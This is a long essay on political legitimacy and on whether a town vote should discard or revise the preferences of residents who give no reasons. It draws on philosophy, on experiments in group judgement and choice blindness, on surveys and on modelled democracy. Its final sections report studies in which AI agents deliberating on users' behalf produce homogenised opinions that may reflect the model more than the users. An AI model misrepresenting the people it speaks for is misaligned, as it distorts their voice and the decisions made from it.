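In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Peter (2023) changes her account of legitimacy. Under her Epistemic Accountability conception, legitimacy depends partly on respect for the citizens' will and partly on how decision-makers respond to evidence for what there is most reason to do. When we do know what is right, leaders must act accordingly. A fair procedure was enough in her 2008 account, but it no longer is. This concedes a good deal to Estlund, because evidence for what a town has most reason to do can exist only if there is something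 it has most reason to do.

The new requirement still concerns how the town responds to evidence, so a town that sensibly relied on a mistaken inspection report could satisfy it and build the worse road. The requirement supports a thick standard for factual claims, and a town that ignored the report would violate it. It does not obviously support excluding silent residents, since their silence is not evidence about either road. Peter keeps respect for the citizens' will as a separate condition, which the organisers would also have to meet.

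### Min's compromise

Min tries to combine the two positions. He says that deliberation has strong epistemic value if it tends to reach correct decisions, and weak epistemic value if the exchange of reasons is valuable in itself. When a legislature passes a law, the weak kind is enough, so the law is legitimate if it has survived an inclusive discussion. Once people know its effects, its legitimacy depends on how well it has done by an independent standard. Min's example is Prohibition in the United States, which he thinks was legitimate when enacted but lost support as its bad consequences became known.

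Min supports the value of the exchange partly with a story from the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler. A woman came to a Chicago traffic court with photographs to show that drivers could not clearly see a sign. The judge dismissed her case without a hearing, and she left angry although she had won. The story is decent evidence that people care about being heard. But the value of being heard here seems to be respect, which would put Min on the fairness side of Estlund's divide. Min also says that discussion pools what people know from their different positions in society, as when a Walmart employee tells others that nobody can live on the minimum wage. This benefit is epistemic, but it seems to depend on the employee being right.

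Dividing the two kinds of value by whether they apply before or after the vote also raises a problem. Min argues that without an independent standard of correctness, people who disagree would only be expressing their desires and would have little reason to deliberate. If so, they need the standard before the vote as much as after it.

In the town's case, Min's account supports a mild filter on arguments. He expects participants to set aside reasons that are irrelevant to the question, and he gives everyone a right to speak and be heard. The 30 did not use that right, so they can hardly complain that nobody considered their reasons. That doesn't mean their votes should not count. A thick standard becomes easier to apply a few years later, when the town can count accidents and time the drive to the hospital, but that is too late to guide the vote.

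### Habermas and the placeholder

Trejo-Mathys, in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, argues that Estlund misreads the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas when he accuses him of political nihilism, the view that there are no appropriate standards for judging political decisions. Habermas may look like the clearest example of someone who recognises reasons but no standard of correctness, but he says that a legal order can be legitimate only if it does not contradict basic moral principles. He also says that a good democratic process supports only a presumption that its results are rational, so a citizen can accept the process and still argue that a particular law is wrong.

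Trejo-Mathys distinguishes two things that people call standards. Some are conditions that a discussion must meet to count as justification, such as including the people it affects. Others are considerations that people use within a discussion, such as an existing constitutional right. American states violated a condition of the first kind when they kept most Black adults from exercising their political rights, and this undermined the legitimacy of their segregation laws, whatever arguments the legislators had exchanged.

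He also explains that Habermas uses "good reason" as a placeholder for whatever the participants find convincing in a properly structured argument. He thinks this lets Habermas reject rule by experts more thoroughly than Estlund, who accepts that some people know more than others about justice. For Habermas, a moral norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept its consequences without coercion, and no expert can work that out on their behalf.

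The charge of nihilism therefore fails, but this does not rescue the middle position. Trejo-Mathys himself takes the presumption of rational results as strong evidence that Habermas understands democracy epistemically, just as Estlund does. He also expects Estlund to renew the charge at a deeper level by saying that Habermas cannot distinguish a good moral conclusion from one that people reached in the proper way. He replies in part that people always bring moral norms to the discussion and can use them to criticise new ones.

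But the norms people bring can be bad, as one of Trejo-Mathys's own examples shows. When Mary Wollstonecraft argued for women's suffrage, a writer in the *Edinburgh Review* answered that people would soon demand votes for their dogs. He did not treat the reasons she had given as reasons. If good reasons are the ones that the actual participants find convincing, then hers were not good among readers like him. To say that hers were good all along, Habermas needs good reasons to be the ones that people would find convincing in a fairer discussion. That standard is independent of the discussion that took place, which puts him in the same position as Cohen.

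The *Edinburgh Review* also shows that a thin standard is only as neutral as the people who apply it, because a listener can fail to understand a reason he does not want to hear. Even if the organisers apply it honestly, excluding 40 affected people from the decision weakens the presumption that the result is rational. With a thick standard, Habermas lets the participants decide which reasons are convincing, so the organisers cannot decide for them. The organisers can read the inspection report to the meeting and let everyone vote. If it convinces all 15 people who were worried about the bridge, and nobody else changes sides, North wins by 70 to 30.

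## Evidence on better decisions and on whose preferences are lost

If the inspection report changes 15 people's minds, the town is better informed and nobody has lost a vote. The organisers' rule, by contrast, treats a stated reason as a sign that the person who gave it judges better than someone who stayed silent. Experiments can test that claim, and psychologists and political scientists have done a lot of relevant work, although they rarely had such a rule in mind.

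### Good reasons for false beliefs

Estlund and Landemore both expect discussion to give citizens better reasons for their political beliefs, and better decisions to follow. Siscoe (2023), in *Epistemic Democracy and the Truth Connection*, is willing to grant that discussion improves citizens' reasons but questions whether better decisions follow. Philosophers have found it hard to explain how a belief's being justified is connected with its being true.

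Descartes wanted justified beliefs to follow with certainty from the evidence, but very few everyday beliefs do. On a more popular view, reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields more true beliefs than false ones. The usual counterexample is someone whose experiences exactly match an ordinary person's but are produced by a demon. She has the same reasons for her beliefs as the ordinary person and seems just as justified, yet most of her beliefs are false.

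One could say instead that good reasons make a belief more probable. Siscoe objects that this probability is hard to define across all the situations in which someone might have those reasons. The belief is true in infinitely many of them and false in infinitely many others, and either kind can seem to outnumber the other depending on how the situations are grouped. In the demon's world, a democracy could deliberate well and still choose badly every time.

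Siscoe grants that these objections are not decisive, and the town has little reason to worry about demons. The natural reply to him is that good reasons usually lead to the truth in the actual world. He answers that this makes the case for democracy contingent, since the same reasoning would favour theocracy in a world where divine revelation was the best guide to the truth. That may trouble a philosopher who wants to defend democracy everywhere, but the organisers are choosing a rule for only one town. A contingent connection between good reasons and truth would be enough for them, though someone would still have to show that it exists.

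An ordinary mistake illustrates Siscoe's point better than the demon does. If the inspector had tested the wrong bridge, residents who trusted his report would have an excellent reason for a false belief, while someone who merely felt uneasy about the bridge might be right with hardly any reason.

Siscoe writes about the reasons people have, but the organisers observe only the reasons people state when asked. The resident who has walked the southern fields for forty years has a reason but does not state it. Someone else may state a reason that he made up on the spot and that played no part in forming his preference. So the rule works only if people who state reasons usually have them, and people who have reasons are right more often than people who don't.

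### One minute of discussion

Some of the most favourable evidence for exchanging reasons comes from a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which an audience of 5,180 people answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first wrote down their answers alone, with 20 seconds per question. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

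The average of all the first answers had 52 per cent less error than individual answers did, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. Among the 280 groups (1,400 people) that handed in complete answers, averaging the answers that just four groups agreed on through discussion gave 49.2 per cent less error than averaging all 1,400 first answers. Individual error also fell after discussion, by 31 per cent on average. A second chance to think explains little of the improvement, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3 per cent on questions the groups had not discussed.

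Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules that the groups could have used to improve their answers without exchanging reasons, such as averaging their numbers or following whoever seemed most confident. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. The researchers then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students in groups of five and asked how each group had reached agreement. Students gave the description "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average rating of 7.7 out of 10, the highest of any description. These ratings are only self-reports, but they are consistent with the simulations.

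The laboratory had as many students as the town has residents, so the town could copy the procedure. It could seat people at 20 tables, ask each table how many lorries a day would use the new road, and average the answers. A single town meeting might not work as well. In the experiment, one or two agreed answers were no better than the average of the first answers from the same number of people, and the advantage appeared only when the researchers combined answers from several separate discussions. After discussion, answers within each group became more similar while those of different groups moved further apart, so combining groups preserved some diversity.

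These results support revision. Overall, the average of people's final private answers was even more accurate than the average of the groups' agreed answers, though the difference varied by question. The town could therefore let people talk and then count everyone's vote. The experiment doesn't similarly support exclusion, because it did not sort people by whether they had given a reason. Three of the seven simulated rules did give some members more influence, based on their confidence or reluctance to change their minds, and all three did worse than the discussions.

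### Seeing other people's answers

Groups do not always gain from knowing what their members think. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of 12, six factual questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Before answering again, the students saw the average of the group's previous answers for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and nothing for the rest. They sat in separate cubicles and could not speak.

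When students saw other people's answers, their own converged, but their collective error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, by roughly one person's answer on each side. The students nevertheless became more confident. A town council that consulted such a group might mistake its close agreement for accuracy.

Collective error equals average error minus diversity, which helps explain what happened. If diversity falls and collective error stays the same, average error must have fallen by the same amount. The students therefore moved closer to the truth on average, but they also differed less, so their errors cancelled out less. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* measured individual error directly in groups of six. Over three rounds of a game in which participants guessed proportions, the median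 error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that influence helps when people exchange reasons but not when they see only numbers. Lorenz and colleagues studied each group of 12 separately, whereas the largest gains in Buenos Aires came from combining groups. Becker, Porter and Centola also found benefits without any exchange of reasons. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), they let American Democrats and Republicans see numerical estimates from members of their own party on politically charged factual questions. Both parties' estimates became more accurate, and the gap between them shrank.

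*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence on the wisdom of the crowd* describes the earlier findings as conflicting and, as its title indicates, links the effect to how people's first estimates are spread. A literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that small groups can be more likely than large ones to track the truth, depending on how strongly biased their members are.

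These findings complicate the case for revision, because residents who hear that most of their neighbours favour South may drift towards South without learning anything. The town could reduce this risk by collecting private answers first and having people discuss the arguments before anyone announces a tally. The organisers' rule would not reduce it, because a resident who has followed the majority can easily repeat the majority's reason.

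### Strawberry jam

Asking people to explain a judgement can also change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. As The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes the experiment, each student tasted five jams. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote down why they had chosen their university subject. The correlation between the students' rankings and the experts' was 0.55 for those who wrote about their subject and 0.11, close to no relationship, for those who wrote about the jams.

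A second study asked 243 students about college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to criteria that are easy to name but not especially important. Evaluating many features makes the options look more alike.

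A filter that kept only the jam ratings accompanied by reasons would have kept the worse half, and the organisers need to explain that result. But the experimenters decided who had to give reasons, so the study shows that demanding reasons can damage a judgement, not that people who volunteer reasons judge worse than people who stay silent. The residents also had longer to think about the road than the students had to think about jam.

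The MIT Press Reader raises further doubts about the jam study. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they gave, perhaps because they wanted to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any reactions, so they may have confused one jam with another. In an early version of the experiment, students who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but there were only five of them. *Thinking too much or too little* (Tordesillas and Chaiken, 1999) re-examined the causes of the effect with a modified procedure, again using college courses. It did not independently repeat the jam study, which still rests on 49 students.

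It is also odd to say that a student is wrong about which jam she likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured people's later satisfaction with their own choices, which is a harder standard to dispute. Students chose a poster to take home, some after thinking about why they liked or disliked the posters. About three weeks later, those who had thought about their reasons were less satisfied with their choice. The researchers admit that attitudes formed by thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive, but they think people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone.

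None of this makes intuition a better guide in general. In an early experiment on choosing cars, which the MIT Press Reader also discusses, 60 per cent of people who were distracted from thinking chose the best of four cars, compared with 25 per cent of those who deliberated. But a later experiment with almost 400 participants found no such advantage, and about 60 per cent chose the best option whichever way they decided. So the 30 silent supporters of North cannot claim that their instincts are more reliable than their neighbours' arguments, only that being able to list reasons is weak evidence of good judgement, especially about things that are hard to put into words.

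### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Research on choice blindness provides more direct evidence of the difference between having reasons for a choice and producing them when asked. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which people looked at pairs of photographs and said which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but in 3 of the 15 trials he used a card trick to hand them the other one. People failed to notice 87 per cent of the switches at the time. Some of them explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

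Later studies found the same effect with moral and political opinions as with faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey that secretly reversed two of their answers on moral questions. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one change, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before. During a close Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers on issues that divided the left from the right. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* reports that participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers.

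Researchers elsewhere have reproduced the effect, with some differences. In Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found that participants accepted altered answers but, unlike participants in Sweden, did not change how they intended to vote. They were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the change, so they probably retained some trace of their original opinions. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly.

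Suppose that a clerk accidentally swaps the two roads on a resident's form and then asks her to explain her answer. She might well argue fluently for the road she had rejected. Under the organisers' rule, the town would count that preference as reasoned and discard the genuine preference of her silent neighbour. If people can explain choices they never made, a good explanation does not prove that the speaker formed her preference for the reasons she gives.

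One response is that deliberation requires more honesty than this. Moscrop (2015), in *Can we deliberate*, argues that defenders of deliberation need people to state the reasons that actually move them. He thinks motivated reasoning, in which people unconsciously look for support for what they already want to believe, seriously threatens that requirement.

Requiring that a stated reason be what actually led to the preference seems too demanding for discussion, but about right for deciding whether to exclude a preference. A reason can be useful to other people even if the person giving it invented it afterwards. If a resident likes North for no particular reason and then points out that it shortens the drive to the hospital, her neighbours can check the distance and vote accordingly. But an invented reason is poor evidence of whether her own preference deserves to count.

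Choice blindness should also worry supporters of revision a little, because it suggests that a misleading summary of someone's views could change those views. But a resident who votes after the discussion has another chance to notice that the summary was misleading.

### What deliberative polls can measure

Most of these experiments can measure error because the correct answer is known. The height of the Eiffel Tower and the number of murders in Switzerland are on record, and the jam study could compare participants' judgments with those of experts. Most political choices have no such answer, or none that people can check before they vote. The town can eventually count the lorries on the new road, but it cannot check the value of the wood on the northern route in the same way. Evidence that residents are good at estimating lorry numbers would therefore not show that they are good at weighing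 lorries against trees.

Deliberative polls come closer to real politics, but they lack a clear measure of accuracy. The political scientist James Fishkin designed them to find out what people would think if they had time and information. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together, usually for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question experts and politicians, and then answer the survey again in private.

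*Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes a British poll that brought about 300 people to Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime. The participants learned a good deal about the subject and changed their minds on many of the policy questions. Factual questions have right answers, so the gain in knowledge was real. The new policy opinions were not necessarily better, because a briefing can be accurate and still leave out an important fact. But people who have learned relevant facts usually have a better chance of choosing policies that serve their own values, which is a reasonable argument for revising opinions through deliberation.

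List, Luskin and colleagues, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), looked for a different benefit. Majority voting can go round in circles when there are three or more options. Suppose the town has to choose a small, medium or large road, and its residents rank the sizes as follows:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
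| 35 | Small | Medium | Large |
| 33 | Medium | Large | Small |
| 32 | Large | Small | Medium |

Small beats medium by 67 to 33, medium beats large by 68 to 32, and large beats small by 65 to 35. Whatever the town builds, a majority would prefer something else. The last 32 residents cause the problem, because they like large roads best and medium ones least. If discussion leads them to see the choice as one about size, they may rank medium above small. Medium then beats small by 65 to 35 and still beats large by 68 to 32, although nobody has changed their first choice. Preferences are single-peaked when everyone likes options less the further they are from their favourite on a shared scale.

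List and colleagues found that deliberative polls moved preferences closer to this pattern, mainly on less prominent issues and among people who had learned the most. This benefit does not require that there be a right answer, and the medium road could still be a mistake. The benefit also depends on people changing their own rankings. If the town instead discarded the last 32 ballots, the small road would win, beating medium 35 to 33, even though 65 of the original 100 residents preferred the large road to the small one.

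### Who says "don't know"

Many opinion surveys apply a mild version of the organisers' rule. They offer a "don't know" answer, or first ask whether the respondent has an opinion, and then report only the opinions of those who give one. Researchers have good reason to do this, because people sometimes give opinions on things they know nothing about. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues asked people about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and about a third offered an opinion when the question gave them no easy way to decline.

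In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), the political scientist Scott Althaus found that people who say "don't know" in American surveys tend to be less informed about politics. They also tend to have less education and lower incomes, and are more often women. A question that encourages them to say "don't know" will therefore collect better-informed answers from a less representative group.

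Adam Berinsky showed that missing answers can change what a survey seems to find. In *Silent Voices* (2004), he argues that polls understate American support for redistribution through welfare policy, because the people who don't answer would favour it more than those who do. On race the bias is in the opposite direction, because some people say "don't know" to avoid expressing an unpopular view. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999), he found that polls understated opposition to school integration for this reason. His correction for these missing answers also predicted the result of New York's 1989 mayoral election better than the raw polls had, which suggests that many people who would not state a preference had one and voted on it.

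Berinsky's findings do not show that everyone who stays silent has good motives. Some of the 30 might be hiding a motive that Goodin would want to launder, such as a wish to keep the road away from their own houses and near those of people they dislike. But people may answer "don't know" out of ignorance, embarrassment or hostility, and a rule that drops all the silent votes does not distinguish between these reasons.

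Offering a "no opinion" option may not improve the quality of the answers that remain. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), using nine experiments in three household surveys. People with less education were the most likely to choose the option, and people chose it more often late in an interview and when they were making little effort. Removing the option did not make answers less consistent over time, although it should have if many of the people who chose it had no real opinion. The researchers concluded that offering the option may prevent surveys from recording some meaningful opinions.

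A person can hold the same mistaken view for years, so consistency doesn't show accuracy. Still, this is about the closest survey research comes to testing the organisers' assumption, and the assumption did badly. Pollsters can also correct for the loss of certain people by giving more weight to similar people who did answer. Elections have no such correction, so people who drop out lose their influence.

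### Who speaks and who persuades

Sanders and Young objected that discussion favours people whom society has trained to argue. Experiments can show how much this depends on the rules. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker put people into 94 groups of five to discuss how a society should distribute income. They randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether the group had to decide by majority or unanimously.

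In most of the mixed groups, women spoke less than three quarters as much as men, and other members tended to see people who spoke less as less influential. Women spoke about as much as men when there were few of them and the group had to decide unanimously, or when there were many of them and the majority decided. This is likely because a lone woman can block a unanimous decision, so the others have to find out what she thinks. Under majority rule, the others can ignore women unless there are enough of them to form a majority.

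The difference also affected what groups decided. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* (2014), Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert found that women in majority-rule groups talked more about children, families and the poor when the group included more women. These groups also chose more generous support for the poor. So when women say little in a meeting, the group can miss considerations they would have raised, and the people who stay silent in one group might have spoken in another. The organisers' test would record this as a difference between residents, even though the seating plan and the voting rule helped produce it.

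Deliberative polls look much more equal. Alice Siu's *Deliberation and the Challenge of Inequality* (2017) draws on their records to argue that more privileged participants need not dominate a well-designed discussion. *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, is the broadest test. It covers 21 deliberative polls and compares how opinions moved in each small group on each issue, for a total of 2,601 cases. If the advantaged had dominated, groups would have moved towards the views that richer, better-educated or male members held at the start. The researchers found no regular or strong movement of that kind, and the slight pattern they did find ran in the opposite direction. Fishkin, who invented the format, co-wrote the study, so independent confirmation would be welcome, but the number of cases is impressive.

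These results conflict less than they seem to. The experiments on gender measured speaking time and perceived authority, while *Deliberative Distortions?* measured changes of opinion, and a man can speak at length without changing anyone's opinion. The settings also differed, because moderators in deliberative polls are trained to invite quiet people to speak and restrain those who talk too much, whereas the groups of five had nobody to do this. Participants in a deliberative poll also do not have to reach a collective decision, and they give their final opinions in private, which makes it harder to pressure them. Since the polls combine all these features, it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

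Even with good moderation, some people may still be better at giving reasons than others. In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll* (2018), Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues scored the speeches at EuroPolis, a deliberative poll with participants from across the European Union. Some ordinary citizens met every standard of good deliberation, and participants changed their opinions more often when the discussion included well-reasoned arguments. But working-class participants were less likely to contribute at a high standard, so a filter that required good reasons would probably have removed more of their answers to the final questionnaire.

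### Findings that separate exclusion from revision

Some of the evidence counts for or against both kinds of filter. Siscoe's doubts about justification apply to anyone who expects better reasons to lead to truer beliefs. The experiments in Zurich show that residents can influence one another without improving the group's answer. This is a problem for revision, but also for the organisers, who would be filtering the same residents after the same influence.

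The strongest evidence for revising preferences rather than excluding them comes from the Buenos Aires study, where discussion improved people's private answers and the researchers could average them without first deciding whose judgement to trust. The jam and choice-blindness studies weaken the case for exclusion in particular, because they cast doubt on whether a stated reason is a sign of good judgement or even of a genuine preference. The survey experiments show that removing reluctant respondents changes who is represented without making the remaining answers more consistent. EuroPolis shows that the ability to give reasons varies with social class.

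The organisers have no study that sorts people by whether they offer reasons unprompted and then compares how often the two groups are right. They could try to run one before the vote by asking residents about other roads in the region whose traffic and accidents are already on record, and inviting them to explain their answers. But if the residents who give reasons are right 60 per cent of the time, excluding the others improves the odds of a correct decision only if the others are right less than about 55 per cent of the time. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing 55 from 60 per cent takes roughly 1,500 answers from each group, so each of the 40 silent residents would have to answer nearly 40 questions.

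## Whether a statistical or AI filter can show that it gives better answers

The 40 silent residents are unlikely to answer 40 questions each about other people's roads. Simulation seems to avoid this problem, because a model could learn from thousands of people elsewhere how knowledge affects preferences, and then estimate what these 40 would want if they knew more. The organisers would not have to decide whose judgement to trust, but they would have to show that the model's estimates lead to better decisions than the votes they replace.

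### Modelled democracy in four steps

The most detailed proposal of this kind needs only ordinary statistics. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, would let every adult take part in an election and then use a model to estimate what the public would have preferred if it had been well informed. He takes the method from Scott Althaus, whose 2003 book also showed who tends to answer "don't know". It works as follows:

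1. Interviewers ask people what they prefer, record facts such as their age, income, education and religion, and give them a short quiz on politics.
2. Statisticians fit a logistic regression, an equation that estimates how likely a person with a given background and quiz score is to hold a given preference.
3. They raise everyone's quiz score to the maximum, leave everything else as it was, and calculate the probabilities again.
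4. They average the new probabilities, and the result decides the election.

Suppose a retired driver gets two of the quiz questions right, and the equation gives her a 60 per cent chance of preferring North. If she had answered every question correctly, it would give her a 45 per cent chance. So the town would add 0.45 of a vote to North's total and 0.55 to South's.

Althaus found that full information would move the share of Americans who hold a given view by 6.5 percentage points on average. The average individual shift was larger, at 12.8 points, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total. The simulated informed public was less conservative than the real one on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. Correcting for information changed the collective preference on nearly half of the questions about governance.

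Election results seem harder to change. Ahlstrom-Vij cites simulations of six elections each in the United States, Canada and Sweden. The winner stayed the same in every American presidential election, but one Canadian result would probably have changed, as would two Swedish ones. He expects larger effects over time, since parties would start to court the simulated voters instead of the real ones.

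His own example is Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Using a 2017 survey of 2,194 people, he found that support for Remain would rise from 49.4 to 54.5 per cent if everyone were fully informed. Although the method is meant to avoid excluding people, this calculation left out a third of the respondents. He removed the 51 who did not know how they had voted, the 348 who had not voted, and everyone with an incomplete answer to another question, which left 1,467. Remain had 50.3 per cent among all those who reported a vote, so dropping the incomplete answers had already moved the figure by almost a point. A second model that allowed for non-voting gave a similar result, with 55 per cent for Remain.

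### What the model holds constant

The size of the shift depends on which facts about a person the model leaves alone. Ahlstrom-Vij tried three versions:

| What the model holds constant | Simulated support for Remain | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 55.7% | 6.3 |
| Demographic facts, party identity and union membership | 54.5% | 5.1 |
| All of these and authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | 2.5 |

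He wants to hold enough constant that the simulated voter is still recognisably the same person, but not so much that knowledge has nothing left to change. He would not hold authoritarian attitudes constant, although they predict votes well, because someone who grows up well informed may never develop them. He does hold party identity constant, because it reflects a person's wider values. But people who learn more may also change party, so his reason for leaving out authoritarian attitudes seems to apply to party identity too. He replies that party identity predicts political views less strongly, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

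No survey can settle which parts of a person are really hers. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models, and the choice of models makes little difference in his example because all three favour Remain. If Remain had started at 46 per cent, the same shifts would have produced 52.3, 51.1 and 48.5 per cent, and whoever chose which models counted as reasonable could have decided the referendum.

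The town has only 100 voters, so it could not run such a model on its own data. Ahlstrom-Vij would not use a model of any complexity with fewer than about 1,000. The town could instead use an equation from a regional survey about roads in general, but people elsewhere have no firsthand knowledge of the southern fields.

### Four quiz questions

In the British example, people counted as fully informed if they got four questions right. The survey asked six, but Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two because they were so easy that they didn't distinguish between people.

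He gives some good reasons to take such a short quiz seriously. Someone who can name several foreign leaders probably knows a lot else about politics. Earlier researchers found that scores on as few as five questions correlate with interviewers' impressions of how informed people are and with how much they take part in politics. In Althaus's results, knowledge also made more difference to groups that tend to know less, such as people who left high school early.

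This is decent evidence that the quiz measures general political knowledge. But the regression compares different people at one moment rather than following people as they learn, so the effect it attributes to knowledge might come from something else that informed people share, such as the newspapers they read. Estlund raised this kind of worry about giving educated people extra votes. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that if critics can name the missing factor, statisticians can add it to the model, and that critics who can't name it are demanding a certainty that no electoral system provides.

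That may be a fair answer to someone who wants to rule out the model in advance, but it does not show that the estimates are accurate. To show that, researchers would have to follow people for some years and check whether those who learned more changed their minds as the model predicted. Ahlstrom-Vij, who calls his paper a pilot study, reports no such test.

He also considers the objection that a quiz misses what people know from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry. He replies that the model preserves this knowledge by holding income, race and similar facts constant. But this preserves only knowledge from experience that a whole group shares. The resident who has walked the southern fields for forty years has the same age, income and education as neighbours who never go there, so the model would treat them all the same.

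### From informed to right

Even a perfect model of this kind would predict only what the town's residents would want if they were informed. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that these informed preferences are their real ones. In his example, a man supports a policy to reduce immigration because he wrongly thinks it will help the economy. When he discovers the mistake, he regrets his choice in a way he would not regret a stranger's. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks this is because the man acted against what he had wanted all along.

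The example is persuasive when a person has a clear goal and a false belief about how to reach it. A resident who chose South because she thought the northern bridge was weak would probably agree that she had really wanted a safe road. The example is less persuasive when learning changes the goal. If a resident reads about woodland birds and starts to care about the wood, it would be odd to say that she had always preferred South.

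The informed preference is not necessarily right in either case. Ahlstrom-Vij acknowledges that informed voters would not be "epistemically flawless", and he wants the model to preserve disagreements about values. He also accepts the political scientist John Zaller's finding that better-informed people are more consistently partisan, partly because they are better at recognising which politicians share their values. If learning moves the two parties in opposite directions on a question of fact, one of them is moving away from the truth.

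He does think that a government chosen in this way would suffer less from public ignorance, which is a claim about results. The most relevant evidence he mentions is a 2008 study by Gábor Tóka, which suggests that informed electorates control corruption better over several elections. This is the right sort of evidence, because people can measure corruption without asking how the voters decided. But it concerns voters who were actually informed, not a model's estimate of what uninformed voters would have done if they had been informed.

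### Habermolt's absent users

A regression can only move people between options that somebody has already listed. Systems built on large language models can also write arguments and proposals on a person's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website on which AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions, joins those that its notes seem to cover, and writes an opinion in the user's name. The agents also propose joint statements and rank one another's proposals. The site then picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares proposals in pairs and can name a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

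By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes scored 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as similar, and longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

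Low and colleagues suspect that the agents' opinions partly reflected the language model's usual output on a topic instead of their users' views. They are cautious because people who agree will naturally sound alike, and only 33 of the opinions came from interviews on the topic. The result is still worrying for a system whose agents mostly act while their users are away.

The researchers also tested whether the winning statements represented the participants, using two language models as judges instead of asking the participants. Each judge read each agent's notes and opinion and chose between the site's winning statement and one that a single AI had written from all the opinions. One judge preferred the site's statement in 62 per cent of clear-cut comparisons and the other in 93 per cent. They disagreed more about statements by an AI told to be specific, which won 26 per cent of the time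 with one judge and 87 per cent with the other. At least one judge must be a poor guide to what the users would think.

Users can correct their agents, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. But only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. The organisers have the same difficulty interpreting the silence of the 30.

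### Agents that argue over a budget

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) reports a larger and better controlled study. Its agents also interview people and then speak for them, but here they discuss how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Another AI drafts the group's budget and revises it during the discussion.

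In 5,947 discussions, the agents represented personas, people whom a language model had invented. The researchers measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one a persona had wanted. If a persona wanted to split the money 40–30–20–10 among four priorities and the group gave each 25 per cent, one fifth of the money would have to move to match her budget, so the similarity would be 80 out of 100.

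Agents had more influence if their personas included instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later, or ran on one company's model instead of another's. Instructions to argue analytically, with structured logic instead of stories and emotional appeals, made no significant difference. An analytical argument is not necessarily a good one, so the experiment does not show that good reasons failed to persuade. But a filter meant to improve decisions should give more influence to better reasons, and these agents gained influence in ways that have little to do with reasons.

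In the second part of the study, 746 Americans each tried three procedures in random order. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent represent them in such a discussion, and gave an interview to a single AI that then wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when the single AI wrote the budget. They generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately.

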